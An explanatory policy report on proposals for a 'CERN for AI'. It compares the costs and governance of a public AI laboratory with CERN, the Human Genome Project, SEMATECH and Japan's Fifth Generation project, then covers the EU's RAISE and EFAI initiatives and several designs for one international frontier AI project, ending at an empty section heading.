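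Particle physics is a poor guide to how long AI equipment stays useful. CERN's Proton Synchrotron started in 1959 and still feeds protons to the laboratory's newer machines. AI chips lose most of their value within a few years, so the American NAIRR Task Force wanted to buy new equipment every two years.

A joint AI laboratory with CERN's income from its members could buy about 20,000 H100 equivalents a year if it spent half of that income on chips. This assumes a price of €30,000 each, as in the gigafactory example, and counts a franc as a euro. If each chip lasted five years, the laboratory would eventually have about 100,000, which is the minimum for one large gigafactory at full size and about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in 2026. It could not keep up with the leading companies on that budget, but it could train models far larger than any European public project has released.

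Delay would also harm an AI laboratory more than it harmed CERN. CERN dealt with its cost overrun partly by finishing the LHC later, and the LHC was still the best machine of its kind when it opened. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has since 2020, the leading companies would be using 25 times as much after a two-year delay. ITER's current plan allows 28 years from treaty to first operation, which would be far too slow for AI. CERN took four to six years from its convention to its first machines, and that would also be too slow unless the AI laboratory rented computers while it built its own.

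CERN has little competition for particle physicists because nobody else has an LHC. A public AI laboratory would have to compete for staff with companies that have the largest machines and usually pay far more. Universities could still send visiting researchers, but the best might leave for a company after learning to train large models at public expense. Some researchers would come because they could publish work that a company would keep secret. Apertus shows that open work can attract researchers on a small scale, with a core team of 17 at two universities, but a laboratory that wanted to reach the frontier would need many more.

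On 15 October 2026, CERN announced a long-term partnership with the AI company Mistral to build a model called Flare, according to Reuters. Flare will be trained on billions of simulated particle collisions, and CERN hopes it will replace some of the specialised programs that now identify particles in the LHC's data. The agreement is a statement of intent, with no published budget or timetable.

The partnership lets CERN work with a team that has trained large models instead of recruiting one. CERN contributes physicists, computing facilities and data that Mistral could not get elsewhere. Enrica Porcari, CERN's chief information officer, said that the work would serve the whole physics community "and be shared". But the two sides have not settled the licence, who can have the weights, or what data outsiders may use, according to KultureGeek's *CERN et Mistral préparent Flare*. CERN's convention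 requires it to make the results of its own research generally available, and its members may have to decide whether that covers a model built with a private company.

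## The Human Genome Project, SEMATECH and the Fifth Generation project

A public AI laboratory would have many commercial rivals, unlike CERN, whose collider has none. Three older public programmes also worked in fields where companies were active. The Human Genome Project (1990–2003) sequenced human DNA while a private company raced to do the same. American chip companies formed SEMATECH in 1987, with federal money, to try to win back markets from Japan. Japan's Fifth Generation project (1982–1992) tried to build a new type of computer for artificial intelligence.

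### The Human Genome Project's cost and division of work

The Human Genome Project set out in 1990 to determine the order of the about 3 billion chemical letters that store hereditary information in human DNA. Planners expected it to finish by 2005 and cost $3 billion. NHGRI, the American government's genome research institute, reports that most people think the actual cost was close to that, although nobody could add up exactly what each country spent.

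Sequencing human DNA took only a small fraction of the Human Genome Project's money. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Budget* also lists new laboratory technology, computing methods, research on the ethics of genetics, and studies of bacteria, yeast, worms, flies and mice. Similarly, the final training run takes a small share of research compute at the AI companies that Denain and Wu studied.

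Twenty universities and research centres in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and China sequenced the genome, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Human Genome Project* (2024). Sequencing divides well among institutions because two centres can read different stretches of DNA at different speeds on different machines and still combine the results. OpenEuroLLM can't combine its computing time on four supercomputers in the same way.

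### Releasing data every day

The Human Genome Project's funders and scientists agreed on rules for sharing data at a meeting in Bermuda in February 1996. According to yourgenome's *How did the Human Genome Project make science more accessible?*, centres had to put every human sequence in the public domain, release it within 24 hours of completion, and tell the Human Genome Organisation (HUGO), an international association of researchers, what they intended to sequence next. Centres were to release even unfinished stretches of one or two thousand DNA letters within a day.

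The previous American policy had allowed centres six months to release data. Under the new policy, a centre that held data back could expect a worse review of its next grant application. HUGO's *Summary of Principles Agreed at the First International Strategy Meeting* (1996) notes that legal constraints might make the rules hard for some centres to follow. The rules took about two years to become formal policy.

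The idea of sharing data daily came from biologists who studied a small worm, *C. elegans* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, *The Bermuda Triangle*, 2018). It helped them check each other's work and coordinate who did what. According to the legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg, the Human Genome Project's leaders also wanted to discourage people from patenting genes.

### Celera's entry

In May 1998, the scientist Craig Venter formed a company, Celera, to sequence the whole genome within three years. The public project's leaders soon announced that they would finish in 2003 instead of 2005 and release a draft before then, to put most of the genome in the public domain as soon as possible. Previously, they had aimed for a nearly perfect sequence. Many observers attributed the change to Celera, and the timing supports that view.

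The rules on data also helped Celera, which could download the public project's sequences every day but showed its own early data only to a few paying customers. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera stopped there, and the public project continued until April 2003. Its final sequence covered over 90% of the genome, which was as close to complete as the technology of the time allowed, according to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*.

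The Human Genome Project's target did not change between 1990 and 2003, and anyone could measure how much of the genome had been sequenced. Its leaders could therefore change the deadline, the order of work and the quality of the first version without reopening debate about the goal. The Human Brain Project's leaders had no such agreement about their goal.

### What Celera's terms cost other researchers

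Between 2001 and 2003, Celera held some genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. Academics could use the data free for non-commercial research, but nobody could redistribute it, and a company that wanted to sell a product had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, although they knew the public project would release the same genes by 2003.

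The economist Heidi Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, used these genes to measure how restrictions on data affect later research. Of 27,882 known genes, 1,682 had been under Celera's terms. She compared them with other genes sequenced in 2001:

| | Celera genes | Other genes |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers per gene, 2001–2009 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Share of genes with a diagnostic test by 2009 | 3.0% | 5.4% |

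These raw figures overstate the effect of Celera's terms. The public project had started with genes of known medical importance, such as the one linked to Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes were probably less interesting on average. Scientists had also written fewer papers about Celera's genes before 2001. When Williams adjusted for those earlier papers, the gap shrank to 20–30%.

She then followed the same genes over time. After a Celera gene entered the public domain, researchers published about 0.11 more papers on it each year. The increase lasted, so it did not come only from researchers holding back finished papers until the restrictions ended.

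Her cleanest comparison used only Celera's genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them again in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and the number of earlier papers on a gene did not predict which year it fell into. The two groups soon had similar numbers of new papers each year. But scientists continued to know less about how genes in the later group affected diseases and other traits, and the results are consistent with a permanent loss of one year of research.

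Williams did not try to judge whether Celera's entry was good overall. If it made the public project finish two years earlier, that could easily outweigh slower research on 6% of genes. She suggests that a lump-sum reward, such as a government payment to the company to publish everything at once, might have worked better than Celera's terms.

Other kinds of ownership may do less harm. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found that gene patents on average had no important effect on later research. This may be because patents are public documents, whereas Celera's customers could not pass on the data they had bought.

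For language models, the study supports publishing training text more strongly than publishing weights. A scientist who wanted to study one of Celera's genes had no substitute for it, but a researcher who can't download one model can usually use another. Like a gene, good text in a small language can be hard to replace, because there may be only one large collection. BigScience could redistribute fewer than half of BLOOM's datasets, and Williams's results suggest that such restrictions do real harm even if they end within a few years.

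### SEMATECH's change of plan

Japan overtook the United States in semiconductor production in 1985. According to the National Academies, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore recalled that Japanese factories made two to three times as many wafers (the silicon discs that hold the chips) as American factories with the same equipment.

In August 1987, 14 American companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, formed SEMATECH to develop manufacturing methods that all of them could use. The Defense Department, which worried about relying on foreign chips, contributed up to $100 million a year to match the companies' money. Each member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members also lent engineers to SEMATECH's site in Austin, Texas, for 6 to 30 months. SEMATECH's rules barred it from selling chips.

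The members first planned to spend more than 80% of the budget internally, building a factory in Austin and using it to test advanced production methods. In 1989, an internal study found that members expected to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their most advanced factories from American suppliers. SEMATECH's managers concluded that the suppliers might not survive, and shifted money from production methods to contracts with equipment makers. By 1991, about 48% of the budget went to outside research and the Austin factory was using only about 60% of its capacity, according to *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

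SEMATECH's delay in changing its focus was expensive. It spent $349 million of its first $990 million on building and running its facilities, according to GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992). GAO thought that a careful study of the suppliers at the start might have led to a cheaper factory. Three members, LSI Logic, Micron and Harris, left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had moved from developing better production processes to giving cash to equipment companies.

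SEMATECH shared its results less freely than the Human Genome Project. At first, equipment makers had to wait a year before selling non-members any machines developed with its help. SEMATECH suspended this rule in late 1991 after heavy criticism. GAO interviewed executives of ten chip companies outside the consortium, and most said their companies were too small to afford the $1 million minimum for membership. The companies had generally benefited only slightly, if at all, but half of the executives thought SEMATECH was making the American industry more competitive.

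### The dispute over SEMATECH's effect

American chip companies recovered in the years after SEMATECH began. SEMATECH's own final report, *SEMATECH 1987–1997*, states that the American industry had regained world leadership in manufacturing by 1992. In 1992, GAO expected only parity with Japan in equipment and found it "not clear" how much of the improvement in market share was due to SEMATECH.

One measure of manufacturing skill is yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. GAO published these figures from VLSI Research, a firm that tracked the industry:

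| | 1981 | 1986 | 1987 | 1989 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 55% | 60% | 60% | 74% | 84% |
| Japan | 45% | 75% | 79% | 85% | 93% |

The gap fell from 19 to 11 percentage points between 1987 and 1989, when SEMATECH was still getting started, and by only two more points by 1991. VLSI Research credited SEMATECH with narrowing the gap, but some of the gain must have come from work the companies were already doing.

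Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, point out that American firms were also helped at the time by a fall in the dollar, a trade agreement with Japan that limited foreign competition, and the growing importance of microprocessors relative to memory chips. They considered the recovery too hard to explain, so they studied the members' research spending instead.

Irwin and Klenow reasoned that if companies had joined SEMATECH to fund research that would benefit everyone but that none would pay for alone, members' total research spending should have risen. If they had joined to avoid repeating each other's research, it should have fallen. Irwin and Klenow believed that only the first motive justified a subsidy, because companies already have an incentive to save money.

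One study compared 71 American semiconductor companies, including six SEMATECH members, using data from 1970 to 1993. After allowing for differences between companies and years, it estimated that membership reduced research spending by about 1.4% of sales, apparently because members had stopped duplicating work. Members in the sample had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, so the reduction was about $300 million, or 9% of the industry's research spending.

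Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, found serious problems with this analysis. Twelve of the 71 companies did not make semiconductors, and the published results had two sets of figures under the wrong headings. When they reran a version that counts every company equally, the reduction almost disappeared, but it remained at about 1.5% of sales in a version that gives large companies more weight. They added 46 companies and five more years of data, but the estimates were still imprecise. They concluded that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat.

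Flamm and Wang also rejected the argument about subsidies. Suppose two companies each need $30 million of basic research before they can start their own $20 million project, which would earn $40 million. Alone, each would spend $50 million to earn $40 million, so neither would go ahead. If they share the basic research, each spends $35 million and both projects become profitable. Sharing raises total research spending from nothing to $70 million, even though neither company benefits from the other's project. A change in spending therefore can't show which motive the companies had or whether a subsidy was justified.

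The members' decisions are better evidence. After federal funding ended in 1996, the companies kept paying for SEMATECH and contributed more than they had before. They evidently thought it was worth the money, though that doesn't prove taxpayers also got good value. Much of its value to members probably came from the 1989 change of plan, which was possible because the companies that used the equipment also ran the consortium.

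### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982. The name refers to four earlier generations of computer hardware, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. The planners expected computers to soon spend much of their time reasoning with stored knowledge. According to the project's *Aim of the Project*, the central function of such machines would be "logical inference using knowledgebases".

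The Fifth Generation project used logic programming, in which the programmer gives the computer facts and rules, and it works out what follows from them. For example, a program might contain the facts that Ana is Ben's parent and Ben is Carla's parent, and a rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. If asked for Carla's grandparent, the computer would find Ana. The project's engineers planned to make this fast by having many processors follow different lines of reasoning at the same time.

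A new central institute, ICOT, did the work with staff from Japanese computer manufacturers. It built special workstations and then five models of a "parallel inference machine", the largest with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum. The museum calls the system the fastest and largest of its kind in the world, although few similar systems existed. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million. That is about two years of SEMATECH's budget.

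Meanwhile, companies kept improving ordinary microprocessors, which they sold in such numbers that they could spend far more on each new design. ICOT's machines were prototypes with almost no customers. Logic programs could also run on ordinary computers, so the special hardware had to stay much faster to be worth buying. ICOT effectively conceded this after 1992. It gave its software away, and a two-year follow-on project adapted its programming language to run on standard Unix computers, according to KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*. ICOT closed in March 1995.

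The larger effort, which was based on logic, also failed. Writing down expert knowledge as rules took a great deal of work, and the rules worked badly for exceptions. Today's language models do not rely on such rules.

Some experts at the time rated the project highly. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised it for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software, and for its "enormous gains" from parallel processing. But the evaluators came largely from the same field. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, acknowledges an "insider's view" after about a year as a visitor at ICOT. The evaluators were better placed to judge whether the machines worked than whether anyone outside the field needed them.

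Supporters also credit the project with training people. Ishikawa counts around 100 young engineers who worked on it. Their experience of parallel programming would plausibly have been useful in later jobs, but the number of staff is little evidence of what they went on to do.

ICOT mostly built what it had planned, so poor execution doesn't explain the outcome. The planners had fixed the programming method at the start and designed the hardware around it, which left little room to respond when ordinary computers caught up.

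### Where a public language model fits

Like the Fifth Generation project, a public project that trains a general language model from scratch may deliver what it promised after companies have moved on. This risk is smaller in one respect, because public teams use the same chips as companies and similar methods, and a training run takes months instead of a decade. A team that makes a poor choice can try again if it still has money and computing time.

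How much a team can change its plans depends largely on its funder. The Apertus team could lengthen its training run partway through, whereas BigScience had to work within a fixed grant. The European Commission set a minimum model size for the Grand Challenge, so EUROPA can choose its own design but can't train a model below that size on more text, even if its experiments show that would work better. If the Commission had instead required a certain score on agreed tests, the engineers could have made that choice.

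No language-model project has a target as stable as the human genome. The best model keeps changing, as the teams in South Korea's competition know. Preparing training text is more like sequencing the genome. Institutions can divide the work by language, as the genome centres divided the DNA, without having to share a supercomputer, and the text stays useful after the models trained on it are out of date. But the quality of text is harder to check than that of a DNA sequence, and new text keeps appearing, so the participants would need to agree at the start on how much text is enough.

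SEMATECH is a better guide for tools that competing companies could share, such as test sets and training software. OpenEuroLLM mostly produced such tools in its first year. Its partners could test the tools' value by asking whether companies would pay to maintain them after the EU grant ends, as SEMATECH's members did. But that test would undervalue work on small languages, whose speakers may need the tools most and have the least money to pay for them.

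## The European plan for a CERN for AI

Researchers had been calling for a "CERN for AI" for several years before Ursula von der Leyen took up the idea in July 2024, while seeking a second term as president of the European Commission. In her programme she promised a European AI Research Council that would pool Europe's resources much as CERN does. She did not say whether the council would run a laboratory, award grants or only coordinate national programmes. The Commission has since applied the CERN comparison to projects without a laboratory. In December 2026, seven EU countries announced a project that would have a laboratory.

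### A €30 billion design

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, published the proposal *CERN for AI* in September 2024. CFG proposed a public laboratory with its own researchers and very large computers to work on advanced AI that people could trust. It estimated the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, most of it for computing.

If the laboratory had €30 billion and spent half on chips and half on buildings, electricity and staff, it could buy 500,000 H100 equivalents at €30,000 each, the price assumed for the gigafactories. That is a third of Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 in 2026. It might keep the laboratory within reach of the leading companies, but it would not put it ahead of them. The laboratory would cost €10–12 billion a year, eight to ten times what CERN's members pay.

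In January 2025, CFG published a second report, *Building CERN for AI*, on how to run the institution. It based much of the proposed organisation on ARPA, the American defence research agency founded in 1958 and now called DARPA. DARPA hires programme managers for a few years each. A manager proposes a goal, picks university and company teams to work on it, and can stop paying a team that makes too little progress.

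A strong programme leader suits AI better than CERN's way of working in one respect. CERN's governments approve a machine and then spend decades building and using it, but AI methods can change within months. The leader could drop a failing approach without asking every member government. Japan's Fifth Generation project lacked this freedom because it fixed its programming method at the start.

But DARPA's model depends on finding very good leaders, and the agency answers to only one government. Countries that had paid billions for a joint laboratory would probably object if a programme leader stopped funding one of their teams.

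Germany is trying a similar method on a much smaller scale. In July 2026, its Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation (SPRIND) chose ten teams to build AI laboratories that could compete with American and Chinese ones within a decade. Each team can get up to €26.5 million without giving up equity, from a total of €125 million, according to SPRIND (2026). That is enough to fully fund only four teams, so most will get less. SPRIND pays in stages over 24 months and hopes that up to three winners will then raise about €1 billion each from investors.

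### Whether researchers need to be in one place

DARPA has no large laboratory of its own, and the teams it funds stay with their employers. A joint laboratory could work the same way or bring its researchers to one site.

The main argument for a single site is that much of the skill in training large models is never published. The Apertus engineers had to work around several faults in their supercomputer before their training run became stable, and people usually learn to handle such problems by working beside someone who has seen them before. A single site is also easier to secure and may attract researchers who want strong colleagues. But many good researchers won't move, and every member country would like to host the site.

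Lin, Frey and Wu (2023) provide the largest body of evidence in *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas*. They analysed 20 million research articles and 4 million patent applications from the past half-century and compared teams in one city with teams spread over several. To measure whether a paper changed its field, they used a disruption score based on later papers:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

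Here a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of the works in its reference list, b is the number that cite both the paper and works in the list, and c is the number that cite only works in the list. If a is 30, b is 10 and c is 60, the score is (30 − 10) / 100 = 0.2. A positive score means more people treated the paper as a new starting point than as an addition to earlier work.

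About 28% of papers by teams in one city had a positive score, against about 22% for teams more than 600 kilometres apart. For patents, the figures were about 67% and 55%. Lin, Frey and Wu also found that distant colleagues worked together mostly on later, technical tasks such as analysing data, and less often on conceiving the idea or designing the research.

These results don't show that distance itself caused the difference, because nobody assigned the teams at random, and scientists may choose distant partners for projects that were never going to be radical. Citations are also an indirect measure of a breakthrough. Most of the data predate good video calls and come from teams far smaller than the hundred or so people who built Apertus.

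Two other studies come closer to isolating the cause. In *Virtual communication curbs creative idea generation*, Brucks and Levav (2022) randomly assigned pairs of people to invent uses for a product either in the same room or by video. The video pairs produced about 15% fewer creative ideas but were no worse at choosing the best one. A field experiment with engineers in five countries gave similar results. The tasks lasted only minutes, so the findings may not apply to a research programme that lasts years.

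In *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, Catalini (2018) studied laboratories that had to move because of asbestos removal on a Paris science campus. The university had limited choice over where to put them. Laboratories that became neighbours were about three times as likely to start working together. Those that later moved apart kept collaborating, but their research topics diverged.

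The studies support bringing people together while they choose problems and get to know each other, but give less support to keeping everyone on one site permanently. The advantage of a single site is also modest. Even if distance caused the whole gap in the first study, a spread-out laboratory would produce as many disruptive papers if it could recruit about 27% more researchers of equal ability.

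### What the Commission did under the name

The Commission first applied the CERN label to its planned AI gigafactories, which are large computing facilities. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, von der Leyen presented them as a partnership that would let all scientists and companies, "not just the biggest", develop very large models (European Commission, 2025). *Inside InvestAI* (RCR Wireless News, 2025) lists the promised AI Research Council as a separate item in the same package. By the time the tender opened in July 2026, the gigafactories were an "industry-led initiative" (Avcioglu, 2026, *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories*).

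The research council became RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. The Commission launched a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. It describes RAISE as a virtual institute that connects scientists with money, data, training and computing time that other bodies provide. Much of the work applies AI to other sciences.

Neither project is much like CERN. The gigafactories will belong to companies that sell computing time, while RAISE has no laboratory or supercomputer. Hoos and Irgens consider a single place for people and equipment essential to CERN's success, and neither project has one. The RAISE pilot's budget is about a tenth of what CERN's members pay in one year and a three-hundredth of CFG's estimate.

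Member states had already settled the EU budget to 2027, and a pilot inside an existing programme needed no treaty. The Commission could fairly cite these reasons for starting small, but they don't justify calling the result a CERN.

### The European Future AI Initiative

France, Germany and the Commission were meanwhile planning a project closer to CFG's idea, called the European Frontier AI Initiative. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* called it the world's best-funded non-profit AI initiative and expected it to launch in the first quarter of 2026. CFG asked the founders for a clear mission, good ways of sharing resources, proper security, nimble governance and leaders who understood both technology and politics.

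In February 2026, the planners were considering a non-profit laboratory but had not decided on its funding, location or leadership, according to Bertuzzi's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (2026).

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission at a summit in Paris. It is probably the same project under a new name, given the overlap in founders, legal form and research plans. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the French presidency's communiqué, describes pooling public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory.

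The founders want to set up two bodies, as the news site Libnanews explains:

1. **A public consortium.** The countries will pool computing time in a European digital infrastructure consortium, or EDIC, a legal form that lets several EU members run a digital project together. Each country must follow its own procedures to join.
2. **A laboratory.** This will be a non-profit European company with the consortium as its shareholder. It will hire researchers, choose projects and divide the computing time among them.

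This structure avoids the treaty that CERN and ITER needed. It also leaves scientific choices to the laboratory, while governments control the body that owns it. The laboratory's independence will depend on its statutes and on who appoints its director.

An advisory committee will help choose the leaders, the first research topics and the rules for sharing public computing time. Its members include Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany's Max Planck network, Marylou Gabrié of the École normale supérieure in Paris and Piotr Sankowski, who directs the Polish research institute IDEAS.

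Another member, Menna El-Assady, works at ETH Zurich, but she sits on the committee in a personal capacity and Switzerland is not a founder. The country hosts CERN and its universities built Apertus, so leaving it out would deprive the laboratory of useful experience. The Commission has restricted Swiss participation in European research before, denying the country full access to Horizon Europe after it broke off talks on a broad agreement with the EU in 2021. The two sides signed a deal to restore access only in November 2025.

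Libnanews reports that the EFAI consortium will be open to other states, but it isn't clear on what terms a country outside the EU could join. SPRIND has been more flexible, and two of its ten teams are Swiss.

### Research aims

EFAI's founders want the laboratory to work on problems that are too big for a university team and too far from a product for most investors. Their list includes new training methods, simulation, tools that speed up scientific research, and world models. A world model predicts how a scene will change after an action, such as what happens to a stack of boxes when a robot pulls one out. The laboratory's leaders will decide which topics come first.

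Press accounts differ on the plan's purpose. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes a frontier-model laboratory that would reduce reliance on American and Chinese suppliers. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) mentions only a collaboration to foster start-ups.

A laboratory can do long-term research and also produce companies, but the two aims lead to different choices about what to publish. The founders promise open science and also expect spin-off companies, whose investors may want exclusive rights to a result.

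### What the billion euros consists of

The French presidency values the resources for EFAI's first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners account for €800 million over five years. They include the American chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns Lidl. The Polish newspaper Super Express attributes more than €800 million to these two companies alone, while Libnanews lists them among the founding partners without giving a figure for each.

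The private contribution combines money, computing time and help from engineers, and the founders have not published how much of it is cash. The cash share matters because researchers need salaries. Assuming a cost of €250,000 a year per member of staff, the laboratory could employ about 320 people for five years if half of the €800 million were cash, but only 64 if a tenth were.

AMD's role also complicates the claim to sovereignty, because the company can gain from research software that runs well on its chips. The laboratory could benefit too if it gets time on LUMI, which uses AMD chips.

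The seven countries are studying whether to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years, equal to about 11,400 GPUs running continuously. At the rental prices used earlier, that computing time would be worth $150 million to $300 million a year, or at least $750 million over five years. Adding the private €800 million gives well over €1 billion, so the official total probably leaves out most of the computing time or values it far below market prices.

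For a European public project, this is a lot of computing. One year's allocation would cover more than 16 runs like Apertus's main one and is about seven times what OpenEuroLLM has received in all its grants. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 246 million H100-hours, which would use about two and a half years of the allocation.

The hours may also be hard to combine in one training run. If each of the seven countries reserved an equal share on its own machine, the largest run could use about 1,600 GPUs. Apertus's main run would take five months on that many, instead of about three weeks on all 11,400. The founders have not said which sites will supply the hours or how the countries will divide them.

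It is also unclear whether the hours will come from new machines. If EuroHPC has about 50,000 GPUs, the rough figure used for EUROPA's prize, 100 million hours would take nearly a quarter of their time. Other researchers would then lose some access unless countries used national machines or capacity they buy in the gigafactories.

### EFAI against the earlier estimate

| | CFG's 2024 proposal | RAISE pilot | EFAI |
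|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | €30–35 billion over three years | €107 million | more than €1 billion, partly in kind |
| Laboratory | yes | no | yes, not yet set up |
| Computing | its own large machines | time on existing machines | up to 100 million GPU-hours a year, under study |

EFAI's €1 billion comes to about €200 million a year over five years. Adding the computing time on top, valued at the highest rental price and with a euro treated as equal to a dollar, raises this to about €460 million a year. CFG estimated that €10–12 billion a year was necessary, so EFAI would have roughly 2–5% of that.

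The gap is less damaging if the laboratory concentrates on world models and new training methods. Researchers can test many ideas on small models, and €200 million a year would pay for far more of these tests than a university can afford. But an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and the laboratory would need a partner with more computing power to check. EFAI has far too little money if governments expect it to replace American and Chinese frontier models, as Telecompaper's description implies.

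Private companies announced larger sums in Paris. Eighty companies presented about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News, and Mistral and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, agreed to develop European computing capacity. Some of that capacity might one day serve EFAI, but no agreement provides for that use.

As of early December 2026, the laboratory had no director and no announced site. The founders had not chosen the licences that will determine which results, models and weights universities and companies outside the project can reuse. They plan to start operations in the second quarter of 2027 and to name further contributors then. The countries must set up both bodies and formally reserve the computing time before researchers can begin.

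## Proposals for one international frontier project

EFAI would add one more laboratory to those already building AI. Some researchers have proposed a larger project in which countries would build the world's most capable AI together, mainly to make it safer and share control over it. They often call this a "CERN for AI" too, but disagree about which countries would join and whether companies could still build their own frontier models.

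### Four designs

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes two bodies that would work alongside private companies. The Frontier AI Collaborative would buy access to advanced models, or pay companies to develop them, and pass them on to countries that lack them. It is partly modeled on Gavi, which pools money to buy vaccines for poorer countries. The AI Safety Project would study how to make AI reliable and hard to misuse, using its own computers and models that companies agree to share. Ho and colleagues expect the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to start the Safety Project, and other countries to join later. Findings about safety would be public, while members could jointly own inventions with commercial value or license them cheaply. Neither body could stop a company from building a model. The Collaborative's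 only means of influence would be to offer its technology to countries that accept certain rules, such as limits on military AI.

Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, written around the end of 2024, proposes a civilian project that would eventually overtake every private one. It has four steps:

1. Companies and governments design highly secure chips and data centres together.
2. They pool safety research, test each other's models and agree on conditions for going further.
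3. They combine computing power, engineers and trade secrets to build AI well beyond human ability.
4. They share the benefits, through online access or through weaker models that others can run themselves.

Brundage wants the United States to lead. Its closest intelligence partners and the countries most important to chipmaking would join early, and eventually every country would take part. Members would increase their commitments gradually. For example, one company might commit 1% of its computing power, a rival would match it, and the first would then go to 3%. Companies could go on building less advanced models. To deal with outside rivals, Brundage relies mainly on the project's lead over them and on ordinary intelligence work. He leaves open who would own what the project makes, which is a large gap because companies would be handing over their trade secrets.

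*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter jet, which Lockheed Martin develops for the United States and several allies that share the cost. The allies could include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some EU countries. The US government would probably make the final decisions after consulting them, and the computers would be in the United States. Members would use the models online, or licensed organisations in each country would hold copies of the weights.

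Belfield would limit private frontier models through chip sales instead of a ban. Chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, perhaps exclusively, and companies would get them only when the partnership moved on to the next generation. A company could join the partnership or build smaller models. Belfield would exclude China from the partnership because of the risk of spying, and controls on chip exports would also hold China back.

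The strictest design is in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), which proposes one guarded laboratory, perhaps in Singapore, as the only one allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can outperform people at most valuable work. Any country could sign the treaty and share in the benefits, but only vetted researchers would see the most sensitive work. Training runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal anywhere else. Cloud companies would have to block them, and members would refuse to sell AI chips to countries that stayed out. *Taking control* (2023), a wider plan for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI, includes the same laboratory and a global cap on computing.

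That limit was low even in 2023. GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year, used about twenty times the limit by Belfield's figures. The ban would also have stopped some public projects. Apertus 70B used nearly seven times the limit and South Korea's A.X K1 used about twice the limit, while BLOOM and EuroLLM-22B stayed below it.

These designs come from a small circle of researchers. Brundage co-wrote the paper with Ho and thanks Belfield and Hausenloy for comments on his own plan, so their agreement on pooling is weaker evidence than four independent conclusions would be.

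### The case for pooling

Brundage mainly argues that a single project would have time to be careful. Companies with similar models have a reason to cut safety checks, because any delay lets a rival overtake them. A project far ahead of everyone could stop when its tests went badly, because even a small rival that ignored safety couldn't catch up.

The argument depends on how large the lead is. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The argument also depends on the leading companies joining, because a joint project without them would be one more competitor.

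Pooling would also bring together experts who work for rival companies. The best security engineer helps only one developer, which may not be the one with the most capable model. In a joint project, companies would look for faults in each other's models, and outside scientists could study the inner workings of the most advanced model without its weights becoming public. Companies could do some of this now by contract, without merging their work. They would find it harder to agree on a common rule for when to stop development, because the company that stopped first would lose customers.

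Brundage also argues that it would be unfair for any single company or government to decide how much risk to take with AI more capable than people, because everyone would bear that risk. The public might help decide, for example, whether to accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe in return for the next advance.

Belfield compares three kinds of project that could build advanced AI. He ranks them from 1 (best) to 3 (worst) on seven qualities:

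| | Private company | One country | US-led allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate (people accept it as fair) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe (tested before use) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Not adversarial (little racing) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful (unlikely to provoke conflict) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse by its owners | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These rankings are his own judgements, and first place means only that a project is better than the other two. The allied project ranks first on five qualities but last on feasibility.

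Its top rankings for being peaceful and not adversarial are also doubtful. The United States would have the final say and would keep the best chips from China, so the Chinese government might see little difference from a purely American project. Belfield replies that no president could easily persuade several allies to join a surprise attack in secret. He adds that the partners would have to tell each other about their training runs, and could share some of that information with China to reassure it. This would help only if China believed the partners were disclosing all their runs.

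### Concentration of power

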